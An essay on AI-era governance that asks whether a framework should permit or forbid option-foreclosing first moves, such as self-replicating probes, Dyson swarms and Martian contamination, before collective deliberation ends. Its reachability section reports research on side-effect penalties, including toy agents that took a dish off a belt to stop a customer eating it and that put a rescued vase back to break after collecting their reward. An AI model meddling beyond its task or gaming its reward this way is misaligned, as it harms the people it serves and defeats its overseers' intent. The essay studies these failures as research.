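# Permitting or forbidding irreversible first moves before collective deliberation ends

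## The question and the ideas behind it

Some proposals for governing a world with very powerful artificial intelligence would start with only a framework, a minimal set of enforced rules against things like invasions and engineered plagues. Humanity would decide the larger questions later through collective deliberation, which might take a few years or, in the longest versions, many thousands. Those questions include who may settle other star systems, how far people may rewrite their own minds, and what sorts of new minds anyone may create.

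Suppose such a framework comes into force, and three years into the deliberation one company launches a few thousand self-replicating probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from whatever material they find and send the copies on. The company has attacked nobody and broken no rule. By the time the delegates discuss who should settle the galaxy, the probes have been travelling for years at a large fraction of the speed of light. A craft sent to stop them will probably arrive after they do, so the delegates' vote may not change much.

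The launch is a first move, meaning that one party acts on a matter before the deliberation meant to decide it has ended. Many first moves do little harm because others can undo them. The worrying ones are option-foreclosing acts, which permanently rule out some of the outcomes the deliberators might have chosen. Whoever drafts a framework has to permit such acts, forbid them or leave them unaddressed, before anyone has done the thinking that was meant to settle the question.

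### Why anyone would postpone the large questions

Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as deeply as the Industrial Revolution did. Its extreme form is superintelligence, which the philosopher William MacAskill describes in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) as AI far beyond the best humans in every domain. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies how to prepare for such a change.) He thinks its arrival would be more like the evolution of *Homo sapiens* than the invention of the steam engine. If he is even roughly right, people with today's moral views could soon make choices that bind everyone who comes after them.

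MacAskill has worried about those moral views since at least 2018. In two interviews that year, collected in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), he pointed out that Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally serious, defended slavery, and that people today are probably making equally large mistakes without noticing. He concluded that "moral option value" deserves a lot of weight. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

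MacAskill therefore proposed a "long reflection". Humanity would first bring the risk of extinction down to nearly zero. Then perhaps ten billion people would spend ten thousand years debating what is of value, and in that time they would "not really do anything with respect to moving to the stars". MacAskill reckoned that, relative to a future of billions of years, this is like a person spending a few minutes thinking before choosing a career. He wanted to lock in as little as possible and to avoid committing early to one way of doing moral philosophy. He called it reckless for a society to simply tell obedient, very clever AIs to find out what is right and do it, even though he has some sympathy for the view that moral questions have correct answers. In his version, the AIs supply arguments and people judge them, at least at first.

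Toby Ord, another philosopher, built the idea into a strategy in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. Humanity first reaches "existential security", a condition of lasting low risk, then reflects, then acts on its conclusions. Ord wrote of everything after the first step that "the rest can wait". The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes and disputes this line, arguing that some ethical questions bear on which risks to reduce first, so people need answers to them now. In the Future of Life Institute's interview on the book, Ord said more modestly that looking ahead shows that "we can set some things aside for later".

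Someone drafting rules for the deliberation period would also worry that the remaining decisions can wait only if every party waits. A party that expects to lose the argument or its technical lead has a reason not to wait. MacAskill said in 2018 that he would like to see much more work on how to structure the period, and a large part of that work is dealing with impatient parties.

EA Forum's *Long reflection* gathers estimates of how long everyone would have to wait, from "centuries (or more)" to a million years. More recent writing suggests much shorter periods. *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay by one of MacAskill's colleagues at Forethought, notes that Ord never meant the idea as an exact proposal and that nobody could freeze progress for a thousand years. Such a long pause might not be necessary, because once AI can do most intellectual work, a few years of assisted reflection could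 achieve more than humans alone would in a millennium. The length matters a great deal for writing the rules, since a restriction that people would tolerate for five years may be unworkable over five centuries.

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one candidate for something broader that he calls "viatopia", an intermediate stage from which society is well placed to reach one of the best futures open to it, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. His provisional list of what such a stage needs includes keeping a wide variety of futures possible. The problem of first moves therefore arises for any plan that leaves the big questions for later, even if it doesn't call for ten thousand years of philosophy.

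There is also an objection to the whole sequence, which the EA Forum entry attributes to Felix Stocker and the economist Robin Hanson. Getting existential risk down to almost nothing would itself take large, irreversible decisions about space, global government and the enhancement of minds, and those are the decisions that the reflection was for. This seems right to me as far as it goes, 

but a society can put off some irreversible decisions while it takes others. What the objection does rule out is a framework that stands wholly outside the questions it defers.

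### Lock-in

The definition of lock-in that MacAskill prefers, and quotes in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), comes from *AGI and Lock-in* by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, which Forethought's page on Carl Shulman dates to October 2022. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can.) On their definition a feature of the world locks in at a particular time if two things hold:

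- Before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run.
- After it, the uncertainty is significantly smaller, and far fewer possibilities keep a non-trivial probability.

An early event can shape the long-term future without fixing any institution in place. MacAskill's example is whether the United States or China becomes the dominant power after someone builds aligned superintelligence, meaning superintelligence that does what its makers intend. Either country's system of government might change beyond recognition over the following centuries, but which country became dominant could still affect the long-term outcome.

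The definition also covers rulers who could change course but never will. A test based only on whether escape was possible would miss them. Lock-in therefore differs slightly from foreclosing options, since an act can make an outcome very unlikely while leaving it physically possible. MacAskill concedes that "notable" and "significantly" are matters of degree, so a rule that read only "no one may cause lock-in" would give its enforcer no threshold.

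MacAskill argues that there is reason to expect lock-in even though history has been so changeable, because technology may remove the causes of that change. Rulers die, and they cannot fix the values of the next generation or build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes after death. Rivals and inventions also keep upsetting their plans. A single party could start three of the developments he lists on its own.

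Space settlement is on the list because of defence dominance, which means that territory is much easier to hold than to take. If this is true of star systems, whoever arrives first can keep them indefinitely. Owners might later sell or give some away, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first one. Under "finders keepers", the groups that were strongest when settlement began would be the first owners. MacAskill thinks settlement could begin soon after AI starts to speed up technology, because small, very fast craft need so little energy. On his estimate, minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would probably be enough to send them to every star system in the Milky Way and every other galaxy they could reach.

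MacAskill includes designed beings because of how opinions change. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. Moral progress may work similarly, and if so it depends on newcomers who form their own views. But most future minds will probably be AIs, and their makers will be able to choose what those AIs want. A successor mind, an artificial or designed mind that could inherit from, outnumber or outrank existing people, might therefore keep its makers' opinions without the changes that usually occur between generations. MacAskill adds that a dictator with such subjects would hardly need surveillance, since they would sincerely approve of the regime.

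Radical self-modification, a change to one's own mind large enough to lock in or replace one's values or beliefs, could do the same within a single life. A religious zealot might choose to become so certain that no evidence could change their mind. Some changes would also remove any motive to reverse them, as when a person chooses to want to obey a teacher and to keep wanting to. MacAskill thinks this would spread beyond zealots, because communities might press their members to make approved opinions permanent. He worries most about people who alter themselves and also hold power for a very long time.

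He is not certain that any of this will happen. Overall, he guesses that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. The essay gives no model for this estimate, but the case for taking first moves seriously doesn't depend on its accuracy, only on a fair chance that one of these mechanisms works.

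The list of mechanisms begins with institutions that AGI enforces. MacAskill describes how a dominant power could make a constitution last by training an AGI to uphold it, giving that AGI the means of enforcement, storing copies in many places, and periodically reloading the original to check that later versions have not drifted. This is awkward for anyone drafting a framework, because the framework's enforcer could look very much like this AGI. MacAskill also warns that a world which commits itself only to some minimal moral norms could slide into more thorough lock-in. Hanson takes the concern further in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. He argues that any power strong enough to make the world reflect is strong enough to freeze its values, and he thinks MacAskill overlooks that danger in the regulations he favours. The book acknowledges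 a "lock-in paradox", the need to lock in some institutions to prevent something worse, but Hanson doubts that this lock-in would stay limited.

### The night-watchman proposal

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* is one detailed proposal for keeping the first move small. An AI alignment researcher wrote it after a week's visit to Forethought. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. In political theory, a night-watchman state, an idea Robert Nozick popularised, protects people from violence and theft, keeps its monopoly on force, and does little else. The paper applies this idea to countries. The proposal fits best in a world where several powers are racing towards superintelligence, progress is sudden, and researchers have more or less learned how to make AI trustworthy. It might be the centre of a treaty between the United States and China.

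The night watchman's main job would be to keep the peace. It would stop invasions, genocides and large-scale bioterrorism, and leave ordinary crime to national governments. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the system would warn that the attack could not succeed, and if the warning failed, it would destroy the weapons without hurting anyone. It would watch the world only as closely as this work required. It would also block or audit any rival superintelligence, while improving itself so that it could safely let others build increasingly advanced AI. It would also prevent extortion in negotiations and "other kinds of lock-in", such as authoritarian rule enforced by AI.

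The author says the night watchman would lock in almost nothing, because it would not decide how to divide up the universe. Later people, with much better advisers, would decide whether to have a world government and what its constitution should contain. The major powers could, by consensus, amend the system's duties or retire it. The author would not name today's powers in the amendment rule, because a treaty that still gave great authority to a country with hardly any people left would itself be a lock-in.

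That consensus requirement is hard to reconcile with the claim to lock in almost nothing. If every major power must agree to a change, any one of them can keep the night watchman in office for as long as the arrangement suits it. The author leaves the conditions for amendment open and admits that some versions of the role could cause lock-in, so the claim is better read as a goal for the drafters than as a property the design already has.

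In space, the night watchman would do more than keep the peace. The author imagines a treaty from 1700 in which England gave the other major powers all of Canada in exchange for the whole Milky Way outside the Earth, and argues that nobody should honour it today, because the powers of 1700 did not speak for later generations and had no idea how much they were signing away. By the same reasoning, if Singapore now bought a claim to a large part of the reachable universe and sent out probes to colonise it, the night watchman should stop the probes. The author thinks parts of space should open to claims over time but has no detailed account of how.

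Two readers of the proposal objected to this rule. One thought it unnecessary because Spain and Portugal divided the non-European world between them in the Treaty of Tordesillas, and most other countries ignored it. That is a fair objection for claims on paper, but it is much weaker for probes that have already arrived, particularly if defence dominance holds, because later generations can disregard a treaty more easily than an occupied star system. The other reader's objection is harder to answer. Bargaining between countries depends heavily on what happens if they fail to agree. With war forbidden, the fallback on Earth could be existing property rights, but unclaimed space has none. Somebody has to specify a default, and major powers may refuse to sign until they know what it is. If they do refuse, some of the questions that the night watchman was meant to postpone will arise at the first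 meeting.

### A sample draft

The following framework is invented. No government or organisation has proposed it, and a real one would be longer.

- **Article 1.** No one may attack another.
- **Article 2.** No one may build an AI able to overpower the enforcer.
- **Article 3.** All other questions go to a world assembly, which decides by a two-thirds majority.

It keeps the night watchman's core duties and drops the rule about space. It does not cover launches, self-modification or new minds, except minds strong enough to fall under Article 2. The company with the probes has a decent case that it complied. It attacked no one, its probes carry no AI that could threaten the enforcer, and the assembly had not yet voted on settlement. But the wording equally supports a critic's reply that Article 3 gave the question to the assembly, so the company should not have decided it first.

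The drafter has three ways to deal with this. The first is silence, which leaves the text with no rule permitting or forbidding the act. The second is a ban on launches, most likely a moratorium that lasts until a set date, a stated condition or a further decision by the assembly. A ban may not be neutral between people who want to settle space and people who would rather nobody did. The third is a conditional rule, which allows launches that meet certain requirements, for instance that every probe carry an AI enforcer bound to obey whatever the assembly later decides.

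## Testing whether an act forecloses options

Anyone who adds a ban or a condition to the sample draft has to say which acts it covers. The obvious wording, "no irreversible acts before the assembly votes", would cover far too much, because many everyday acts are irreversible. It might also miss acts that look reversible but in practice settle a question for good.

Writers in other fields have had trouble with the word "irreversible". *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, a review of the environmental sciences, found that about three-quarters of the literature it surveyed never explained the terms, though many authors used them to warn or urge haste. In *The Concept of Irreversibility*, the philosopher Manson (2007) distinguished thermodynamic, medical and economic senses, and asked whether each only describes a change or also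 partly judges it. A drafter needs a slightly different division, between acts that are physically irreversible, acts that are merely expensive to reverse, and acts that remove an outcome other people could have chosen.

### Irreversible, expensive to reverse, and foreclosed

Suppose a company burns a tonne of methane to test a rocket engine. The act is irreversible in the strictest sense because, by the second law of thermodynamics, nobody can turn the exhaust back into fuel without using up more energy somewhere else. But it forecloses no important options, since there is plenty more methane and the assembly can still adopt any policy it could have adopted before the test.

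The methane is unimportant because another tonne would do just as well. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, accordingly defines reversibility as "the ability to maintain and to restore the functional performance of a system". Whether a substitute counts depends on how much people value a thing's function and how much they value that particular thing. Only function matters for fuel, but people may value an ancient burial ground for being the original, in which case even a good replica would restore very little.

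The Pathfinder lander and the rovers Spirit and Opportunity probably carried hundreds of thousands of bacteria to the surface of Mars, but they did not foreclose the option of a clean planet. Ultraviolet light kills exposed bacteria within minutes, and those inside the machines lie dormant because Mars is so dry. If later generations wanted Mars clean, they could collect the wreckage and turn the dirt over in the sunlight. This would be expensive, but the effort would not be vastly larger than that of the original missions.

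Breaking into an underground lake with a dirty drill forecloses an option, although drilling takes far less effort than building a city. The bacteria on the drill would have water and shelter from the light, so they might multiply and spread. If Mars has life of its own down there, sterilising the lake to remove the bacteria would kill that too. The assembly could then no longer choose to leave the native life undisturbed, however much it was willing to pay.

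The line between very hard to reverse and impossible to reverse is blurred. The legal scholar Ruhl (2007), in *More on Irreversibility and its Importance*, notes that all systems are irreversible in one sense, since nobody can turn back time. The practical question is how hard it would be to get back to roughly the old course. Ruhl uses the term "high-resistance irreversibility" for cases where the effort may exceed what a society can manage. He adds that irreversibility is neutral in itself and often has mixed effects, which is a useful reminder for drafters inclined to use the word as an accusation.

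Whether a society can undo an act also depends on its resources. A village that cannot restore its eroded soil has lost it for practical purposes, even if a rich government could replace it. Undoing an act may also become much less expensive once advanced AI speeds up technology, so some acts that look permanent today could be reversible by the time the assembly votes. A drafter shouldn't rely too heavily on this, because the same technology could make it easier to defend whatever the first mover has built.

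### Counting what remains reachable

There is a formal way to measure lost options, which comes from research on AI agents. At DeepMind, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted an agent to carry out a task without needless damage, and without a list of every vase it should avoid breaking. They subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward whenever its action made other states of the world harder to reach. The penalty is

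d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the state after the action, and s′ is the baseline state it is compared with. R(s; x) is how reachable state x is from s. In the simplest version, it is the probability of ever reaching x by the best available plan, so it runs from 0 to 1. The sum covers every state x in the set S, and dividing by the number of states gives an average.

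The "max" makes the measure count lost options and ignore new ones. Someone who closes ten options and opens ten others is still scored for the ten closed. A measure that counted only the total would show no change, which would help a first mover argue that the new options make up for the lost ones. They may, but the assembly should judge whether they do.

Because relative reachability averages over many states, its penalty also grows with the size of the loss. A cruder measure depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, so it gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase or a hundred. In one test, the agent had to move a box to reach its goal. It couldn't fully undo a push in either direction, but pushing the box into a corner ruled out far more options than pushing it sideways. Agents trained with the cruder measure pushed the box into the corner, while those trained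 with relative reachability took a slightly longer route and pushed it sideways.

A drafter could go badly wrong in choosing the baseline. Suppose Mars has three underground lakes, and each will end up either untouched or settled, giving eight possible outcomes (2 × 2 × 2). Nobody can make a lake untouched again after a base has drilled into it. If a company drills into lake A, only the four outcomes with lake A settled remain. Compared with the day the framework began, the company has closed four of the eight outcomes, a score of 0.5.

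Suppose a rival's craft had left Earth before the framework existed and would have drilled into lake A a month after the company did. If the company had stayed home, the same four outcomes would have remained, so its score against this baseline is 0. A rule with a threshold anywhere between 0 and 0.5 would forbid the same act under one baseline and permit it under the other.

The list of outcomes matters too. Suppose the assembly also cares whether the company or the rival holds lake A, and whichever arrives first never gives it up. Lake A can then end up in three ways, which makes twelve outcomes in all.

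| Outcomes on the list | Baseline | Closed by the company | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8: each lake untouched or settled | The day the framework began | 4 | 0.50 |
| 8: each lake untouched or settled | The company stays at home | 0 | 0 |
| 12: also who holds lake A | The day the framework began | 8 | 0.67 |
| 12: also who holds lake A | The company stays at home | 4 | 0.33 |

Krakovna and colleagues tested what each baseline would encourage by putting an agent in a toy sushi restaurant, where a dish moves along a belt towards a hungry customer. Eating the dish is irreversible, so an agent judged against the starting state had a reason to prevent the meal, and it took the dish off the belt. An enforcer judged the same way would have a reason to stop everyone from changing anything, including things that don't concern it.

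Using a world in which the agent had never acted as the baseline stopped the meddling, but it could also make the agent undo its own work. In another test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt that was carrying it toward destruction. Under some versions of the penalty, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase broke in the baseline world. A "stepwise" baseline, which compares each action with skipping only that action and projects the later effects of both, worked best in the researchers' tests. The penalty still depends on what would happen if the agent did nothing. If a driver on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes, so spilling coffee over the seats would add no penalty.

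Unlike the agents in these toy worlds, people can excuse a first move by saying that someone else would have made it anyway. If the company and its rival are both still preparing to drill, each can say this about the other. Each then scores zero on the eight-outcome list when measured against its own inaction, so neither counts as responsible for the loss of the lake. A framework could avoid this by using a baseline in which *everyone* refrains from first moves once the framework is in force, while natural processes and craft already on their way continue. A rival's drill would then excuse the company only if it was already descending, and not if it was still part of a business plan.

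A second adjustment is to whose options R measures. In the experiments, R measures what the agent itself could reach. For a framework, it should measure what the assembly, or anyone who would carry out its decision, could reach. Otherwise, a settlement that only its founder can dismantle may count as reversible even though the assembly can't undo it.

Nobody will calculate this score for a real civilisation, because the exact calculation is already impractical for anything much more complicated than a small grid. Some outcomes also matter much more than others, so each would need a weight. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning such weights from human feedback, but here that feedback would come from the people whose disagreement is the reason for deliberating. The measure is still useful because a drafter who applies it has to write down a baseline and a list of outcomes before arguing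 about a verdict.

### Questions to ask about an act

In practice an official with a proposed act on the desk would need questions that people can answer with ordinary evidence.

1. *Can the actor undo it?* A promise to reverse course is worth little if the actor might refuse, go bankrupt or die. If only the actor can undo the act, the option survives at the actor's pleasure, and the assembly has reason to treat it as closed unless the actor hands over the means of reversal. It should also ask for a demonstration. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, notes that outsiders may never know whether an attempted repair is enough.

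2. *Can anyone else undo it, at what cost and until when?* The deadline is easy to forget. Somebody might be able to clean a contaminated borehole in the first week but not a contaminated lake ten years later. If the assembly expects to vote in five years and the chance to repair the damage ends after two, the official should count the option as closed from the start, unless somebody has the authority to act sooner.

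3. *Does it spread by itself?* Something that doubles every month grows about four-thousandfold in a year. An estimate of the clean-up cost made on the first day therefore says little about the cost on the day of the vote, and a small act may need more scrutiny than a much larger one that stays put.

4. *Does it use up something shared?* Taking a tenth of a deposit of ice leaves nine-tenths for other purposes, but ten companies can all make that argument. The answer also depends on substitutes. Using up one deposit among thousands is like burning the methane, while using up the only ice that preserves a record of the early solar system is closer to destroying the burial ground.

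5. *Does it change who deliberates?* Some acts leave every outcome physically possible and alter the body that chooses among them. Imagine that the assembly has 180 seats, one per country, and that a bloc of 54 countries opposes some reform. The other 126 can pass it, since two-thirds of 180 is 120. Members of the bloc then split themselves into smaller countries, each with its own seat. The first nine new seats make no difference. With the tenth there are 190 seats, a two-thirds majority takes 127 votes, and the reformers still have 126.

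An act forecloses an option if nobody can undo it and it removes something the assembly might have wanted, whatever the answers to the other questions. Spreading and depletion mainly show how quickly a reversible act will become irreversible. A change in who deliberates needs separate treatment because an official who looked only for physical damage would miss it.

### How reversible steps add up

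The seats also show why a drafter cannot assess acts one at a time. The reformers could have undone any of the first nine by an ordinary vote, but after the tenth, the bloc could block a vote to reverse the arrangement.

MacAskill calls the general pattern "lock-in escape velocity". In his Forethought essay on path-dependence, he gives the example of a world government whose leaders are very likely to stay in power for ten years. They use those ten years to make a further twenty very likely, and the twenty to secure forty more. Nobody has to take a single step that lasts for ever, or even plan to rule for ever. MacAskill therefore thinks the point of no return might come well before anyone has the technology to make a regime permanent.

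An example with invented numbers shows where the "escape" comes from. Suppose a government has a 20% risk of losing power in its first term. If the risk stays at 20% in every later term, the government has only about an 11% chance of surviving ten terms, and it will almost certainly fall eventually. If the risk halves each term, to 10%, then 5% and so on, it has about a 65% chance of never falling. The first term looks the same in both cases, so an inspector would need to watch whether each term makes the next one safer for the incumbent.

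A series of small steps could easily stay under a threshold that applies to each step separately. If every step closes off 5% of the outcomes still open, and the rule tolerates anything below 10%, fourteen permitted steps leave less than half of the original outcomes. The natural fix is to keep a running total from the day the framework begins, across related acts and across parties that act together. This would be a nuisance to administer, and a late applicant may be refused something that an earlier one did freely. But without a running total, people could evade the rule by splitting a forbidden act into small pieces.

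An early step that leads to further steps can also help deliberation. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill imagines that the country leading in AI pauses frontier development for one month. By the end, its leaders may see that they need another month, and later a few more. Or a constitutional convention given a month might write a temporary constitution for one year and then renegotiate it. Short, feasible pauses could grow into a long one that nobody would have accepted at the outset.

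A pause that is repeatedly renewed is hard to distinguish on paper from a government that extends its own rule, since both begin as short arrangements and keep getting longer. The renewal procedure is probably the best way to tell them apart. If a pause lapses unless a body independent of its beneficiaries votes to continue it, opponents have a real chance to end it each time. Renewals are weak evidence of continued consent if the beneficiaries choose who votes, or if the pause continues unless a large majority votes to end it.

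### The objection that everything forecloses something

A sceptic could object that every choice forecloses some option, so a ban on foreclosing options would forbid both acting and waiting. Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon will never get the afternoon back for work. Delay is also irreversible in this sense. If a government postpones drilling for oil in Alaska by five years, the oil will not be available when it otherwise would have been.

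The objection is correct about the unqualified rule, but adding a threshold answers it. Sunstein suggests that environmentalists who stress irreversibility have a more specific concern in mind, either option value or the loss of something qualitatively distinctive, such as a species, which people cannot simply trade against other goods. Both concerns suggest that a framework should protect only particular outcomes.

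One workable version would require permission for an act only if all of the following hold:

- The act would put an outcome beyond the reach of anyone willing to carry out the assembly's decision, and would do so before the assembly is due to vote on it.
- The outcome belongs to a question that the framework expressly defers, and at least a tenth of the delegates have asked to keep it open.
- Nobody could provide an adequate substitute at a cost the assembly could bear.

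The tennis player passes the test easily because nobody has deferred the question of how to spend the afternoon. The company with the methane also passes easily because a substitute is cheap. The dirty drill needs permission if at least eighteen of the 180 delegates, or a tenth, want the Martian lakes left alone. That threshold is arbitrary, but some threshold is necessary. A much lower one would let a single eccentric delegate stop almost anything, and requiring a simple majority would leave minorities unable to protect the options they hope to persuade others to choose.

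The same threshold applies to delay. If the government postpones drilling in Alaska for five years, it can still drill afterward, though drilling may be less valuable by then. But if a comet will pass within reach only once, holding the vote after it has gone forecloses the option of visiting it, just as an act would. The assembly would then have to vote early or choose openly which option to lose.

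Very long delays are harder to classify. Krakovna and colleagues also tested a discounted version of their measure, in which each extra step needed to reach a state multiplies its reachability by 0.99. If each step is a year and every outcome was immediately available before the ban, a five-year ban lowers reachability by about 5%. A 69-year ban lowers it by 50%, as much as drilling into lake A did in the eight-outcome example. Without the discount, neither ban lowers reachability as long as the outcomes remain reachable. Much of the dispute between those who want to start now and those who would rather wait therefore depends on the discount rate, and the drafters cannot choose one without taking a side.

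The threshold also exposes a flaw in the sample draft. Article 3 sends "all other questions" to the assembly, so every human activity, including playing tennis, is officially awaiting a decision unless it involves attacking people or building dangerous AI. For any test of foreclosure to work, the drafters would have to replace that phrase with a list of the questions they mean to defer.

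## Applying the test to space settlement and self-replicating probes

Suppose the drafters replace "all other questions" in Article 3 with a short list that begins with who may settle space and on what terms. An official judging a launch would then need to know how fast the craft travels, how soon somebody can follow it, and what it can build when it arrives, because these determine whether the launch forecloses anything. High speeds take enormous amounts of energy, and almost all the energy within reach comes from the Sun, so control of the Sun's energy may largely decide who settles other stars before the first starship leaves.

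### Outgrowing everyone from inside the solar system

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly two billion times the sunlight that reaches Earth. A country or company could catch more of it with a Dyson swarm, a cloud of mirrors and solar panels orbiting the Sun. A swarm that intercepted a thousandth of the light would receive about two million times as much as Earth does.

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how to build a complete swarm of solar collectors by taking Mercury apart. Automated machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. They use a tenth of their power to launch material into space, and half of that material becomes new collectors, which beam energy back to the mine. Each batch takes five years to process and move into orbit. On these assumptions, the job takes 31 years, and most of Mercury's mass is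 removed in the last four.

The same assumptions show what a head start is worth. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, one square kilometre of collectors can lift enough material for about 134 more each year, and those come into use five years later. If A(t) is the area at work in year t, then

A′(t) = 134 × A(t − 5)

A swarm that grows at a steady rate r must satisfy r = 134 × e^(−5r), which gives r ≈ 0.98, so the swarm multiplies about 2.7 times a year. A party that starts one year ahead has 2.7 times as many collectors as its rival, and one that starts five years ahead has about 136 times as many. If both keep mining until nothing is left, the party with a one-year lead gets nearly three-quarters of Mercury.

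The early stages would look harmless. Ten years before Mercury was fully dismantled, it would have lost only about one part in 19,000 of its mass. An official who waited for visible damage would act far too late, so when somebody applies to land the first square kilometre, officials should ask whether the project spreads by itself.

The exact dates are not very reliable. Refining the metal and building the first factories could take much longer than the paper assumes, while advanced robots might turn rock into collectors in weeks instead of five years. Asteroids may also be easier to mine than a planet. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that such details hardly matter as long as existing collectors can supply the energy to build more. Starting early also remains an advantage under most of these changes.

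Some people who work on space governance conclude that one party could take control of the long-term future at any of three stages. It could first take control on Earth, with the most powerful AI or with self-replicating factories. If nobody does, one party could take the solar system with a Dyson swarm, and if nobody manages that either, one could still take the galaxy. On this view, the solar system matters more than the galaxy because whoever controls it can stop others from leaving. A craft bound for Alpha Centauri might need lasers at home to push it and perhaps to slow it down, and whoever controlled the Sun's energy could block the beam. The same party could also build its collectors closer to the Sun than its rivals' and block their sunlight.

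One objection is that the contest would end sooner, because economies on Earth could still grow by many orders of magnitude and a leader whose growth kept accelerating might pull decisively ahead without leaving the planet. A defender of the three stages can answer that a weaker country might give up competing on Earth and put all its resources into space, where a small early investment grows enormously.

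Another objection is that nobody would get a year's lead, because if a year is so valuable, every party with the machines will start immediately. That makes a single winner less likely, but it wouldn't leave more time for deliberation, since a dozen parties racing to dismantle Mercury would finish at least as quickly as one.

The most practical objection is that almost none of the technology exists. Small, poorly funded groups work separately on space mining and on beaming power, and developing the rest quickly would take a programme larger than Apollo, which nobody could run in secret. This is a good reason to doubt that a mining company will quietly take the Sun in the next few years, but a weaker one if AI does most of the engineering.

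### What companies and governments plan

No company or government has announced a plan to dismantle a planet, but one company already dominates access to space. SpaceX made more than 80% of the world's rocket launches in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), and NASA and the Pentagon both rely on it. A podcast summary in Forethought's *ForeWord* (2026) puts the American share of launch *capacity* at around 99% once SpaceX's very large Starship rocket is flying.

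The podcast's guests, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson, discuss whether the United States could use that lead to keep rivals out of space. Rivals could jam or hack satellites, fire lasers from the ground or attack launch sites. Filling orbit with debris looks like a poor way to keep others out. Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?* notes that rockets carry little shielding today only because collisions are rare, and that builders could add more with a large but manageable increase in weight. Better methods of blocking launches may exist, and armed forces have probably studied them as a way to stop missiles.

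Ordinary business could supply much of the equipment for a first move. Forethought says that near-constant sunlight explains the new interest in orbital data centres, and that the centres depend on Starship bringing launch costs down to about $100 per kilogram or less. A company that built them for profit would acquire solar arrays, robots and years of practice. Each satellite would pass a test applied to it alone, because it is easy to replace or remove, but the accumulated total might not pass.

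Governments are mostly focused on the Moon. In an official 2026 statement quoted on the blog Behind the Black, the United States describes a planned Moon Base as putting the Artemis Accords into practice, and invites the other signatories to take part. The Accords are a set of principles for space exploration that the United States promotes. A base could use up a shared resource even if its owners claimed no territory, because planetary scientists regard a few sites at the lunar south pole as irreplaceable.

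Settling Mars raises a more serious contamination problem than robotic landers did. Milligan (2024), in *Is Space Expansion the Road to Dystopia?*, describes the international policy on planetary protection, which began in the Cold War and aims to keep Earth's microbes away from places that might have life and to keep anything harmful from coming back. Engineers can reduce the microbes on a lander by baking it or wiping it down, but they can't rid a settler's body of its tens of trillions of bacteria.

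As with the dirty drill, the site of a Martian base therefore matters more than its size. The assembly would need to decide before the landing whether to allow even the smallest camp above an underground lake.

A permanent settlement would also change who deliberates. After a few decades, it would have residents who were born there, never agreed to the framework, and could reasonably object to a vote to send them "home". SpaceX already anticipates a dispute over authority in its terms of service, which it uses to ask Starlink customers to recognise Mars as a "free planet" outside the control of any government on Earth, according to Jalopnik's *Like Elon Musk, I Will Be Forfeiting The Earthbound Law Of Gravity*. However, the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for what their companies do on Mars.

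### What it takes to launch a probe

The company in the sample draft wants to go much further than Mars. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the replicator, the part of its probe that makes copies, weighs 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. They defend this figure by comparing the replicator to an acorn, which weighs about a gram and grows into a large tree that uses sunlight to make more acorns. Their cautious upper limit is a 1980 design by Robert Freitas that weighs 500 tonnes and takes 500 years to copy itself, and nobody can build either replicator yet.

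The launcher, perhaps a very long electromagnetic gun, can stay at home. The brakes have to travel with the probe, and they account for most of its weight. For a replicator of mass m that must stop from a speed v, given as a fraction of the speed of light c, the mass at launch is

M = m × exp(artanh(v) / w)

where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent and w measures how much push the fuel gives. Armstrong and Sandberg use w = 0.0843 for nuclear fusion. At 0.8c, artanh(v) is about 1.10, so the exponent is about 13, and 30 grams of replicator needs nearly 14 tonnes of probe. They round this up to 15 tonnes. With brakes that use antimatter, 5 kilograms would be enough even at 0.99c, but nobody knows how to make antimatter in such quantities.

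A 15-tonne probe travelling at 0.8c has about 9 × 10²⁰ joules of kinetic energy. If the launcher wastes half its energy, each launch uses as much energy as humanity now uses in about three years, and three thousand launches use about nine thousand years' worth. But a Dyson swarm that caught a thousandth of the Sun's light and turned a third of that into useful power could supply all three thousand launches in 43 seconds. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a complete swarm could power the launch of two such probes towards each of about 760 million galaxies in six hours.

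That contrast is useful to a drafter. Until somebody builds a Dyson swarm, nobody will have enough energy to launch a large fleet of fast fusion probes, so an enforcer could control launches by controlling the energy supply. Antimatter or lighter braking systems would weaken that control, so it can't be relied on for centuries.

### Catching a probe

Suppose the first craft leaves at speed v₁ and a pursuer leaves Δt years later at a higher speed v₂. After t years, the first craft has travelled v₁t and the pursuer v₂(t − Δt). Setting the two equal gives t = v₂Δt / (v₂ − v₁), so the pursuer catches up at a distance of

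d = v₁v₂Δt / (v₂ − v₁)

If a probe travels at 0.8c and a pursuer leaves ten years later at 0.9c, the pursuer catches it 72 light-years out, 90 years after the first launch. Several thousand stars are closer than that. With the same delay but speeds of 0.99c and 0.995c, the pursuer catches the probe about 1,970 light-years out, which puts tens of millions of stars within the first mover's reach.

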